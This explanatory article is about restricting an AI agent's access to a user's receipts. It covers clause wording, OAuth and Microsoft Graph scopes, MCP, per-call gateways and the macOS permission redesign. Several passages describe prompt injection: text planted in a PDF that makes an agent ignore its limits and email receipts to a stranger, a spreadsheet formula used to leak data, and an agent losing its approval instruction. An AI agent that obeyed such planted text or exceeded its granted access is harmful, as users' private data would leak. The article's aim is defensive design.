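| "only to the companies listed", "only for this task" | Unnamed "trusted third parties"; a contractor's own uses |
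| "under contracts with the same limits", "we are responsible" | Looser terms for contractors; blaming the agent or a contractor |
| "before we add or replace a company" | A new recipient the user hears about afterwards |
| "whichever comes first" | Open-ended access for a stalled job |
| "copies, extracts and summaries" | Deleting the files but keeping what the agent learned from them |
| "without the receipts' contents" | A log that becomes a second copy of the receipts |
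| "for that file and that act only" | Treating one approval as a general one |
| "separately agree to that use" | Consent hidden in the agreement to do the job |

The draft now covers every file in the folder, including photos. The user can add the hotel receipt by name, but the agent won't find it if the user has forgotten about it. A user who worries more about missing receipts than about privacy could let the agent search file names across the drive.

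Whoever writes the clause also chooses the columns. For example, a freelancer whose receipts mix printer paper and groceries needs the individual items, so their clause should include them.

### Three phrases that leave a grant open

How much access "as needed" allows depends on what the access is needed for. The GDPR limits personal data to what is "necessary" for purposes the company has already specified. The first draft's purposes include improving the supplier's services, so "as needed" limits very little. An AI agent may also decide for itself what it needs. If it concluded that it needed the user's bank statements to check the totals, the clause would give the user little ground for objecting.

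A clause that allows "related purposes" is broad, because budgeting advice, loan offers and insurance are all related to a receipt. It makes a link between the old purpose and the new one the only requirement, whereas that link is just one of several factors in the GDPR's compatibility test.

Unlike finishing the spreadsheet, "improve our services" is a purpose with no natural end, because the supplier can always improve its services further or add new ones. The ICO warns more generally that organisations may set their purposes broadly enough to cover every potential operation. When a supplier needs a real file to fix a fault, it can ask for permission to use "a file you choose to send us, to fix a fault you have reported", which doesn't cover the other 239 receipts.

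### Separate consent for training, advertising and human review

The agent can finish the spreadsheet without any of these uses, and they affect the user in different ways. Human review lets a stranger read the receipt. Advertising could involve guessing about someone's health from a pharmacy purchase. Training is harder to reverse than either, because deleting a receipt doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A user might let an engineer look at one failed scan but refuse advertising and training, and they can't make that choice with a single "I agree".

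The GDPR supports separate requests where a company relies on consent. If a written declaration also covers other matters, the request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from them. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Whether people consented freely also depends heavily on whether the company required them to accept processing that the service didn't need. A supplier that refuses to make the spreadsheet unless the user allows training would have trouble showing that the user consented freely.

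The third draft's consent requirement is stricter than the GDPR, which doesn't require consent in every case. Google, for example, relies on legitimate interests for training. A supplier will probably also want to review files without consent when it suspects abuse or a court orders it to. This exception is reasonable if the clause states those reasons and doesn't add "and similar purposes".

### What wording cannot do

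The clause binds Example Ltd and makes clear who is responsible if the agent goes wrong. But it doesn't constrain a model that has a valid token, because the storage service checks the token, not the clause. The third draft allows one new spreadsheet, while a token with permission to create files might allow thousands. Sharma and colleagues simulated requests for permitted kinds of action but with altered details, such as the amount or recipient of a payment, and ordinary OAuth permissions allowed all of them. Their own system, which checks each request against the user's task, blocked all 634 improper requests they tried and allowed all 100 legitimate tasks.

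The supplier can include the clause in the model's instructions, which probably helps. But Summer Yue's agent lost the instruction to wait for her approval, and a line planted in a PDF could cause an agent to ignore a clause that is still in its instructions. If the agent then emails the receipts to a stranger, it has gone beyond paragraph 3 and the user may have a good claim for compensation, but compensation would not undo the disclosure.

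A storage provider can refuse to hand over a file, but once the text of a receipt is on the supplier's servers, the provider's access scopes can't stop the supplier from training on it or showing it to a reviewer. The user then depends mainly on the access clause and the law.

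## Turning the clause into permissions that software enforces

Software can check an agent's actions against the clause in two main places, though even together these checks can't enforce the whole clause. The storage provider checks the access token each time the agent's software requests a file. The agent supplier can also build a gateway, a program that receives every tool call from the language model and refuses those the clause doesn't allow.

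| Part of the clause | What can enforce it | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Receipts 2026" and files the user adds by name | A permission limited to chosen files or one folder | Storage provider |
| The folder as it stands at the start | A fixed list of the 240 files | Storage provider or supplier |
| List, open and read only | A read-only permission | Storage provider |
| Only the official connection | Giving the agent no password and no logged-in browser | Supplier |
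| Stop if the provider withdraws its consent | Cancelling the token | Storage provider |
| One new spreadsheet, saved in "Spreadsheets" | A gateway that allows one new file in one place | Supplier |
| Shop, date, currency and total only | An output format that rejects other fields | Supplier |
| Tell the user which files the agent couldn't read | Ordinary code that compares the file list with the rows | Supplier |
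| Don't follow instructions in a file | **None** that is reliable; the other limits reduce the damage | Nobody |
| Don't use a password in a file | Blocking connections to other services | Supplier |
| Pass receipts only to the listed companies | A list of addresses the supplier's servers may contact | Supplier |
| Those companies keep to the same limits | **None**; only contracts | Nobody |
| Access ends within seven days | Token expiry and revocation | Storage provider |
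| Delete copies, extracts and summaries | Automatic deletion, which the user can't check | Supplier |
| Ask before doing anything else | A gateway that pauses until the user answers | Supplier |
| No training, advertising or human review | **None** outside the supplier's own systems | Supplier |
| The spreadsheet belongs to the user | **None**; this is purely a legal term | Nobody |

The clause is meant to restrain the supplier, but the supplier controls most of these mechanisms. A gateway protects the user well against a model that makes a mistake or follows a prompt injection, but much less against a careless supplier, which can change the gateway or switch it off. The storage provider's limits hold in both cases, so it makes sense to set them first, as tightly as possible.

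### What each file permission exposes

The job needs 240 receipts, but permission to read the whole drive covers 12,000 files, 50 times as many as it needs. Whether the user can grant narrower permission depends on the storage service.

| Permission | Existing files the agent can read | Existing files it can change or delete | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive, per-file | The 240 the user picks | The same 240 | Searching for stray receipts; picking up next month's files |
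| Google Drive, read-only | 12,000 | None | Saving the spreadsheet in Drive |
| Google Drive, full | 12,000 | 12,000 | Nothing |
| Microsoft Graph, general read | 12,000 | None | Saving the spreadsheet in OneDrive |
| Microsoft Graph, general read and write | 12,000 | 12,000 | Nothing |
| Microsoft Graph, selected folder with a read role | 240 | None | Saving the spreadsheet, unless the agent has a write role on another folder |
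| Dropbox, app folder | The 240 copies the user puts there | The same 240 copies | Reading receipts where they are; saving outside the app folder |
| Dropbox, full access | 12,000 | None or 12,000, depending on the scopes | Nothing, if the scopes include writing |

Google's per-file scope, `drive.file`, covers "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app" (*DriveScopes*, Google's reference page for developers). These are files the app creates and existing files the user opens with it or chooses in a file picker. Google recommends this scope and classes the read-only and full scopes as restricted, so a supplier that uses either of those may need a security assessment.

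Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* also says that an app shouldn't request broad access to Drive if its features only let users upload, download or delete specific files. A developer who wants an exception has to show that the app wouldn't work properly without that access.

The per-file scope suits the third draft of the clause fairly well, because files added to the folder later remain inaccessible. But it is awkward for software that works on whole folders. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a forum thread about the file-syncing program rclone, developers debated whether the scope could cover existing files at all, and one asked how a user could share anything with the app. Choosing a folder doesn't reliably open the files in it, so the user may have to select all 240 receipts.

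The bigger drawback is that `drive.file` has no read-only version. An agent that can read the receipts can also edit, share or delete them, and Google's programming interface includes a delete command that skips the trash. The supplier's gateway has to block those commands, and a cautious user should keep copies of the receipts.

Some companies take broad access and promise to use only part of it. Merge's *Why are specific scopes needed for file storage integrations* explains that Merge, which connects other companies' software to storage services, requests read access to a user's whole Google Drive. When its "selective sync" setting is on, Merge processes only the files and folders the user selects. This is sensible, but Google would still give Merge's software any other file it requested.

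Apps access OneDrive through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Its general permissions, such as `Files.Read` and `Files.ReadWrite`, cover all the user's files, and the versions ending in `.All` add files that other people have shared with the user. An app with a selected-resource permission instead has no access to any files until someone with authority over the storage gives it a role, such as read or write, on a particular site, folder or file.

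Microsoft's read role on "Receipts 2026" and write role on "Spreadsheets" would match the clause better than anything Google offers. The agent would still see files added to "Receipts 2026" later, and it could change any spreadsheets already in "Spreadsheets". Microsoft built these permissions for SharePoint and for work or school OneDrive accounts, so a person with receipts in a personal account probably can't use them.

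A Dropbox app can access either its own app folder or the user's whole Dropbox. The developer chooses when registering the app, so the user can't reduce full access to one folder at the consent screen. Separate scopes control reading and writing. The app folder is crude but safe. The user copies the receipts into it, and if the agent ruins the copies, the originals are still elsewhere in the drive. Someone has to delete the copies afterwards.

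### Why a scope can't express a purpose

Suppose the agent opens a pharmacy receipt to copy the total. Later, the supplier's advertising system opens the same receipt with the same token to guess what illness the user has. The storage provider receives two identical read requests, both within the token's scope, so it grants both.

A scope specifies a type of operation, such as reading, and sometimes a set of files, but not an individual read of a particular file for a particular task. The bank transfers that Sharma and colleagues describe have the same problem.

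RFC 9396, an OAuth extension published in 2023, makes requests more precise. Instead of a short scope name, the app sends structured "authorisation details". In the standard's own payment example, these include an amount of 123.50 euros and the name of the merchant. A storage provider that supported the extension could define a format like this for the receipts:

```json
[
  { "type": "file_access",
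    "actions": ["list", "read"],
    "identifier": "Receipts 2026" },
  { "type": "file_access",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "Spreadsheets",
    "maximum_files": 1 }
]
```

The standard defines fields for the type, actions and identifier, and lets a provider add others, such as `maximum_files` here. The provider can show these details on its consent screen and refuse any request that goes beyond them.

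Sharma and colleagues criticise RFC 9396 for the same reasons as finer scopes. It also needs every value in advance, and a task with many steps needs approval for each one. This criticism applies less to the receipts than to bank payments, because the user knows both folders and the number of spreadsheets at the start. The agent would need a second request only for something unexpected, like the hotel receipt in Downloads.

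The extension's main limitation here is that Google Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox haven't adopted it for ordinary file access, which they still describe with scopes. A provider could also add a `purpose` field containing "make a spreadsheet", which would be useful on a consent screen. But the provider couldn't check what the supplier did with the receipt after downloading it.

### Permissions in the Model Context Protocol

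Many agents reach files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools such as "read file" and passes the agent's requests to the storage service.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. When a web-based server uses it, the rules build on OAuth. The agent's software presents a token meant for that server. The server must not pass this token on to Google or Dropbox, so it needs a separate one for the storage service. Anyone checking an agent's access therefore needs to look at the permissions on both tokens, and those on the storage token can be much broader.

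*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code. A user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has connected GitHub's MCP server with an older type of token that has the broad `repo` scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them on every project the user can access.

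The draft MCP rules recommend starting with few scopes and requesting more when the agent needs them. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested whether this leads agents to accumulate too much access, using 23,448 artificial workflows built from Google's published permission tables. Choosing the narrowest option at each step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. The result may not hold for other companies' scopes, since Google's are unusually fine-grained and well nested.

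A draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, describes an agent requesting several scopes together. The user would see fewer consent screens but would sometimes approve access that the agent turns out not to need.

Neither approach checks the details of a call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but by default don't authorise each use. For example, a framework might let the receipts agent have the "read file" tool without checking which file it opens, so the supplier has to add that check.

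Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to expand an agent's permissions temporarily so that they don't accumulate. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can gain more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each addition uses part of a budget that refills gradually. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses, so it has a reason to choose a read-only tool or give back access it has finished with.

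They suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. A multiplier increases the weight as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In their main example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for acting on the outside world in one session. With *n* of these three properties, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − *n*/3), so it is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The third would make it infinite, so the system refuses the action.

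This is a proposal without an evaluation, and nobody knows whether language models would use such a budget sensibly. The forbidden combination also causes trouble for the receipts, which are sensitive and one of which may contain planted text. The combination's third property includes any channel that changes something, and creating the spreadsheet does, so a literal version of the rule would refuse the whole job. An owner would have to exempt creating a new file in a private folder.

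### Limits on where data can go

Reading is low-risk only while the agent can't send anything out, so the supplier can block outgoing connections from its servers except those to the storage provider, the company that runs the language model and any text-recognition service on the clause's list. A planted instruction to email the receipts would then fail because the agent has no email tool and can't connect to a mail server.

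A list of permitted addresses still leaves gaps. Sharing a file with a stranger through Google Drive uses only Google's address, so the gateway has to block the sharing command separately. The spreadsheet can also leak data. If the shop name on a malicious receipt is a formula that loads a web address, the spreadsheet might contact that address when the user opens the file. Saving every cell as plain text prevents this.

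Such rules can easily be too blunt. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a set of rules for an imaginary company. One rule removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Noyan applied the rules to everything a department's agents were allowed to do, as a fallback in case other protections failed. They reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

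Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never used both permissions in the forbidden pair. For example, an agent might need the web and have permission to read uploads, but never read one. Noyan therefore recommends an untested version that applies these rules while the agent works, so that it loses web access only after it has read an upload.

In a trial calculation, Noyan used a list of approved email recipients, instead of a model, to decide when an agent could email outsiders. The share of tasks that lacked a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%, and the grants became more accurate.

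The supplier can also reduce the data in each message. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes unnecessary personal data from tool calls before sending them. For the receipts, it might send a currency converter the sum and the date but not the pharmacy's name. The evaluation covers only 90 scenarios and imitates four language models with fixed changes to scripted calls, so it provides little evidence of how much real agents reveal.

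### Checking each call against the task

A gateway can be stricter than any scope because it can check the details of each call. For the receipts, it would hold the access token itself and give the model only three functions: list the receipts, read one and save the spreadsheet. It would reject any file whose identifier is not on the list of 240, and any attempt to save a second spreadsheet.

The supplier should fix these limits before the agent opens the first PDF. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding-agent system called CapScope that works this way. It limits the permissions for the whole task before any project text or tool output is available, and helper agents can receive only permissions within that limit. If the supplier's limits are fixed in advance, text in a receipt can't widen them, although it could still make the agent write a wrong total.

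A gateway fails if the agent can bypass it. An agent with access to a general command line might delete files without calling the "delete" function, so the receipts agent shouldn't have that access.

Writing separate rules for every task would be tedious. PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, generates them from the user's request. It works in four steps:

1. The user approves the wording of the task and signs it digitally, so that the agent can't change it.
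2. Each service involved uses a language model to translate the task into a short program. This model sees the task and the available tools, but no files or web pages that could contain planted instructions.
3. Ordinary software extracts the calls that the service should expect, including how to calculate each value.
4. When a call arrives, the service compares it with the expected one. Values from other services carry a signature, which stops the agent from inventing them.

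If the task is to pay a quarter of a card balance and the card company reports a balance of $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 to that company. The bank asks the user about a payment of $301 or a payment to anyone else.

The perfect result, with all 634 improper calls stopped and all 100 tasks allowed, came after the researchers reworded vague instructions in the tasks. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through and 29 led to a question for the user. The researchers also wrote the improper calls themselves, changing details such as amounts and recipients, and they describe their benchmark tasks as favourable. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, and each service has to pay for its own.

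PAuth would probably handle the receipts badly. It can't predict what a language model will find in a file, so it treats the result as a value that matches nothing and asks the user. Its small programming language also has no loops, so a program would have to list 240 separate file reads. It suits payments and bookings better, where a few exact values matter.

PAuth also reduces privacy, because every participating service receives the text of the task. Like a scope, it can't control what the supplier does with receipts after downloading them.

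### When no permission is clearly the smallest

Least privilege seems to require the smallest permission that will do the job. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for that permission automatically. The system reads the services' documentation to find out which operations each scope allows, and gives a scope more weight if it allows more operations. It then calculates which combination of scopes covers the agent's plan with the lowest total weight. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the permissions granted.

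Zhu and colleagues tested it with artificial requests for ten real applications, including Google Drive and Dropbox. It increased running time by 1–6%, not counting the time users spend answering questions. They also used it to examine the connectors that linked ChatGPT and Claude to other services in 2025, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Dropbox connector requested scopes covering 44 operations when its advertised features needed 25. Claude's Google Drive connector was described as read-only, but an optional scope allowed it to change and delete files.

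MiniScope doesn't check the details of a call, so an agent with permission to read files can read the wrong one. It also measures a scope by the number of operations it allows, not the number of files it covers, so a scope allowing 20 operations on one receipt counts as larger than one allowing ten operations on 12,000 files.

Xu found a more basic difficulty, that some tasks have no single smallest permission. Two grants can each be enough for a task, with neither containing the other and no smaller grant available. This was true of 29.8–33.3% of tasks built from Microsoft Graph's permission tables and 3.2% of those built around Google's resources.

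One of Xu's examples involves BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. An agent that needs to read information about a BigQuery project can use either of two scopes:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The first scope better limits how much the agent can reach, while the second better limits damage because it allows fewer than half as many changes. The second still permits some changes that its name suggests it would not. Removing the extra operations from either scope would require Google to create a new scope.

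The receipts involve the same choice. Google's per-file scope lets the agent read, change or delete 240 existing files. The alternative is to combine the read-only scope for the whole drive with the per-file scope, used only to create the spreadsheet. The agent could then read 12,000 files but couldn't damage any existing ones. Both options are better than the full scope, but neither is narrower than the other in every respect.

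The per-file scope is the better choice for most people, because a copy of the 240 receipts protects against damage, while nothing can undo a leak of 12,000 files. Someone with irreplaceable originals, no backup and an agent that can't send anything out might reasonably choose the other scope.

Language models don't make this choice consistently. Xu gave six models lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They picked a minimal grant 99% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The tasks came from permission tables rather than observations of real agents, so the percentages don't measure how often users would face the problem.

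### Whether tight permissions block useful work

The main objection to narrow permissions is that the agent keeps stopping to ask the user questions. Answering them may take as much time as the user hoped to save, and the user may then grant access to everything. Whether narrow permissions are worthwhile depends on how wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users compare with the attacks prevented. Existing studies measure only some of these factors.

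| System | Benefit | Refusals or questions | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Stopped all 634 improper calls | Questions in 29 of 100 tasks as first worded, none after rewording | $0.002–0.038 per task for each service |
| MiniScope | Fewer unneeded operations; no measured rate of attacks prevented | Questions for 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests | 1–6% more running time |
| Noyan's task-based scoping | Removed 84.4% of risk-weighted permissions; no attacks tested | 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed | Not measured |
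| Elastic least privilege | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Noyan's evaluation is the best evidence for the objection. It used 600 artificial office tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model was trained on 500 of the tasks to predict these permissions and tested on the other 100. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%.

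The improvement is large, but the measure makes strict systems look better than they are. It also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline is also an agent with all 15 permissions, which is about as bad as a real arrangement could be.

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 left 11% of tasks without a needed permission at Noyan's standard settings, compared with 21% for the small model, but it gave unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with the small model's 23%.

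Interrupting more than one task in five is too often if the agent is supposed to work unattended. Whether it is too often for a person at a keyboard depends on how much time each interruption takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 23 of every 100 jobs need an extra minute of the user's time, and that dealing with a leaked drive would take ten hours. The interruptions average 0.23 minutes per job and the leak takes 600 minutes, so tight permissions save time overall if they prevent at least one leak in about 2,600 jobs. Nobody has good data on how often leaks happen, but a fairly high rate of interruption can still be worthwhile, unless users start approving everything without reading it.

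Interruptions can also be less frequent for low-risk access. Noyan's recommended settings grant a low-risk permission when the model is 40% confident that the task needs it, but require 80% confidence for the riskiest permissions. Similarly, a supplier could let the agent reread a receipt freely but not send one.

In the receipts job, tight permissions add very little work for the user, who selects 240 files at the start and answers a question if another receipt turns up. They work much less well for a request like "find everything I need for my tax return", because the user doesn't know which files to select.

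Google's `drive.metadata.readonly` scope helps with such searches by letting an app see information about files, such as their names and dates, without opening them. The agent could use it to suggest 300 likely files, and the user could then grant access to the contents of those alone. The agent wouldn't have to read the whole drive, but the supplier would still learn the names of all 12,000 files, some of which may be revealing, and the agent would miss any document with an uninformative name.

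## Asking the user for permission

The supplier's gateway can pause and ask the user before any action the clause doesn't cover, but this only helps if the user decides sensibly. They may have only a few seconds to decide, on a phone, without knowing what the agent was just doing.

### What the user has to see

Consent means little unless the user knows which files the agent wants, what it will do with them, where their contents will go, how long the access lasts and what could plausibly go wrong. For the receipts, all of that fits on one screen:

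> Example Ltd's agent wants to read the 240 files now in "Receipts 2026". It will copy the shop, date, currency and total from each into one new spreadsheet in your private folder "Spreadsheets".
>
> The receipts will go to Example Ltd and to the two companies listed here, which run the language model and read scans. Access ends when you accept the spreadsheet, when you cancel or after seven days.
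>
> If one of these companies has a leak, strangers could learn where you shop and what you buy, including from pharmacies.
>
> Allow for this task / Choose other files / Don't allow

The request includes the number of files because people forget what they have stored. Someone who expected about 40 receipts but sees a very different number has a reason to look in the folder before agreeing. The destination is easy to leave out, but without it, the user may assume the files stay on their computer because the app is on their screen.

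The permission screen should base the worst plausible result on what the agent's permission allows, whatever the supplier intends to do with it. Google's per-file scope would also let the agent delete the receipts, so the screen should mention that the user could lose all 240 files. The screen also shouldn't exaggerate the risk. If every app triggers a warning that all the user's data is at risk, the warning can't help anyone choose between apps.

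Ordinary code in the gateway should write the permission screen, using the file names, action and recipient from the actual tool call. If the language model wrote it, a line planted in a PDF could lead the model to describe emailing the receipts to a stranger as "saving a backup". Parkinson and colleagues treat the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile, and the same caution makes sense here.

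### Once, per task or every time

A supplier can ask when the user installs the agent, at the start of each task or before every action.

| When the supplier asks | Questions in the receipts job | What the user knows by then | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | None; the user answered earlier | Nothing about the task | The answer has to cover everything the agent might ever do |
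| At the start of the task | One, plus any exceptions | The folder, the result and the companies involved | Surprises later in the task need another question |
| Before every action | At least 241 | The exact file and act | Hardly anyone would read them all |

Asking for permission at installation has worked poorly. In 2012, when Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the list. Only 3% of their survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android later began asking for the most sensitive permissions while the app is running.

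Asking before every action gives the user the best information, but answering 241 questions at five seconds each would take 20 minutes. Asking at the start of the task is the best default for the receipts, because the user has just described the job and can compare the permission request with it.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Apple has spent the autumn of 2026 redesigning the Mac's broadest file permission because of AI agents, and the results show how hard permission screens are to get right.

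Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says users should have "full transparency, consent, and control" over what apps do with their data. macOS has enforced this principle for files since version 10.15. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the protected places, which include the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive and other companies' cloud storage. When an app first tries to read one of those three folders, macOS asks the user for permission. Fileside (2024), which makes a file manager, praised this design but pointed out that macOS doesn't ask again after a refusal, so a user who changes their mind has to find the right switch in the settings.

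Full Disk Access bypasses these separate questions with a single permission that also gives access to email, messages and browsing history. If the user's Dropbox or Google Drive keeps copies of its files on the Mac, an agent with Full Disk Access can read those copies without a token from the storage provider, so the provider's scopes don't limit that access.

Agents have good practical uses for the permission. *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (Bergmann, 2026) describes agents such as Meta's Muse searching documents, emails, messages and photos, editing files and controlling other programs.

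On 2 October 2026 Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose private data without users fully understanding it. Apple said the permission largely bypasses the Mac's protections so that backup apps can work, according to *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026). Apple also noted that access to a communication app compromises the privacy of the people the user writes to, who never see a prompt.

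The details came on 16 November with the second test version, or beta, of macOS 27.3. System Settings now describes Full Disk Access as designed only for apps that need to copy or scan all of a user's data, such as backup and security software. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, lists what a user has to do to grant it to another app:

1. Open the privacy settings, click the plus button and find the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually had the app in the list already.
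2. Pass over the default button, "Choose Folders", and click "Bypass System Protections".
3. Click a separate red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which only becomes available after the last red button.
5. Enter the password and click "Modify Settings".

This rightly makes the narrow choice much easier than the broad one. The user also learns something new from each separate confirmation, at least the first time, because someone thinking about documents may not have thought about messages.

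Apple made a similar change to the permission for controlling other apps. Users will be able to let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages, according to a report quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). According to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), users can also make apps ask each time they need access.

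The new screens appear only for new requests, and permissions granted earlier remain valid unless users withdraw them themselves. Someone who gave an agent access to the whole disk in September therefore won't see the red buttons for that permission, although they probably need the warning more than a new user does.

### What the second beta left out

In the second beta, an app could not specify to macOS which folders it needed or check which ones the user had chosen. The developer had to write instructions directing the user to System Settings. If users weren't sure which folders to choose, Apple advised them to contact the developer.

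A refused permission is a bigger problem for an agent than for most apps, because the agent may misread the refusal. If it can't open half the receipts and can't tell that permission is the reason, it might report that the folder holds only the 120 it could open. Developers already had trouble detecting Full Disk Access, and in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer reports that the usual test now fails even when the user has granted access.

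The third beta appears to fix part of this with a feature called Private Folders, which a user spotted on 3 December. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, says it lets apps request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. When an app asks for the folder that holds the user's email, macOS shows how many emails are in it and the date of the oldest. According to Neto (2026), in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*, macOS also warns that the app could read, delete, change and export everything there, and that it will have access to future messages.

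Neto's description covers the files and the acts very well. Many people would stop at "18,000 emails, the oldest from 2009" who might not stop at "access to Mail". But it leaves out where the emails will go and what the app will use them for. Jason Anthony Guy, whom Tsai quotes, expects Apple to let developers state a purpose eventually. Apple couldn't verify the stated purpose, but if it were false, users could at least hold the developer to it.

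macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 6 December, so the final release may differ again.

### The objections from Mac developers and users

Many Mac users don't recognise Apple's account of what Full Disk Access is for. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, called the explanation that it is for backups "nonsense" after checking one MacBook Pro. Only a handful of the apps with the permission were backup apps. The others included the launcher Alfred, the file organiser Hazel, two of Apple's own apps and an American football game. Voorhees agreed that agents are risky but feared that Apple would restrict useful tools in order to deal with agents.

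This is a good argument against reserving the permission for backup software, but weaker evidence that all those apps need access to the whole disk. The football game's inclusion somewhat supports Apple's position. According to the Eclectic Light Company, such lists grow because turning on Full Disk Access is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble opening a protected folder, which leaves many apps with access they don't need.

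Tsai, who develops Mac software, complains more specifically that there is no read-only version of the permission. Users might happily let an app read their files if they knew it couldn't damage them, but a developer whose app only needs to read files has to ask for more, which may frighten customers. This is a serious gap for the receipts agent, which only needs to read the originals.

Kevin Grant, another developer quoted by Tsai, would rather have each app present the user with the combination of permissions it needs. Under Apple's design, an app has to handle any combination of folders the user selects. Grant is right that the developer knows more about what the app needs, but the developer also has an interest in asking for too much, so the user should still be able to remove permissions from the request.

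The second beta reminds users with an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another. Some testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window managers they had approved long before. Six Colors (2024) had already called the iPhone's repeated questions about location tracking "supremely annoying", but accepted that apps that can record a screen or track a person could be deeply invasive.

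Apple also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) has some sympathy with critics who say that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access without going through the same screens. They have a point, because a user deciding whether to trust an agent with their messages needs the same information whichever company made it. Viticci still prefers the new system to the old one and thinks folder limits could make cautious people more willing to try outside agents.

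A setting also has to match what the software does, or a user can answer every question correctly and still have the wrong permissions. Tsai still hears from customers who add an app to the Full Disk Access list and then can't find it there. The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC* summarises an April 2026 article on how an app can open a protected folder even when the settings show that it has no access.

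### Microsoft's default for Windows agents

In autumn 2025, Microsoft described experimental Windows 11 agents that could use six personal folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures, once the user had turned the feature on. After criticism, it revised the description in December to say that an agent must ask before using these folders. The user can allow access every time, choose to be asked each time or refuse.

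The change improved the timing by asking users for permission when an agent wanted their files, and it let them give different agents different answers. But in that preview, one answer covered all six folders. To let an agent read receipts in Documents, a user would also have had to give it access to Pictures, which for some people holds 15 years of family photos. Apple's folder choice is better on this point.

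### What a 93% approval rate proves

Viticci predicts that experienced users will "happily click through" Apple's new warnings to give coding agents access to the whole disk. Parkinson and colleagues cite an often-quoted figure from an unnamed vendor, which reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This seems to confirm that people approve nearly everything.

Anthropic published the figure for its agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, when it introduced a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether many of the agent's actions may go ahead. It argued that constant approvals lead people to stop paying attention to what they approve.

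In 93 cases out of 100, the agent waited, the user clicked, and the work continued as it would have without the prompt. These interruptions are a good reason to ask less often.

A 93% approval rate doesn't show that users approve carelessly, because most of a coding agent's requests may be reasonable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which would do harm, and the user approves 930. A careful user could have refused all ten, plus 60 harmless requests that they didn't want. A user who refused 70 at random would let through about nine of the ten on average. To tell these users apart, someone would have to plant requests known to be harmful and measure how often users refuse them.

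The 93% approval rate also comes from people writing software, who may understand a command better than most people understand a file permission, or may just be more used to clicking past prompts. It excludes sessions where users had switched the prompts off. The rate may therefore be different for requests to read people's receipts.

Evidence from web browsers suggests that a warning's design matters a lot. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. Firefox could also remember an exception, while Chrome would warn about the same site again, which may have taught its users to ignore the warning. People do heed warnings when they are rare and the danger is usually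 real. Users continued past only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

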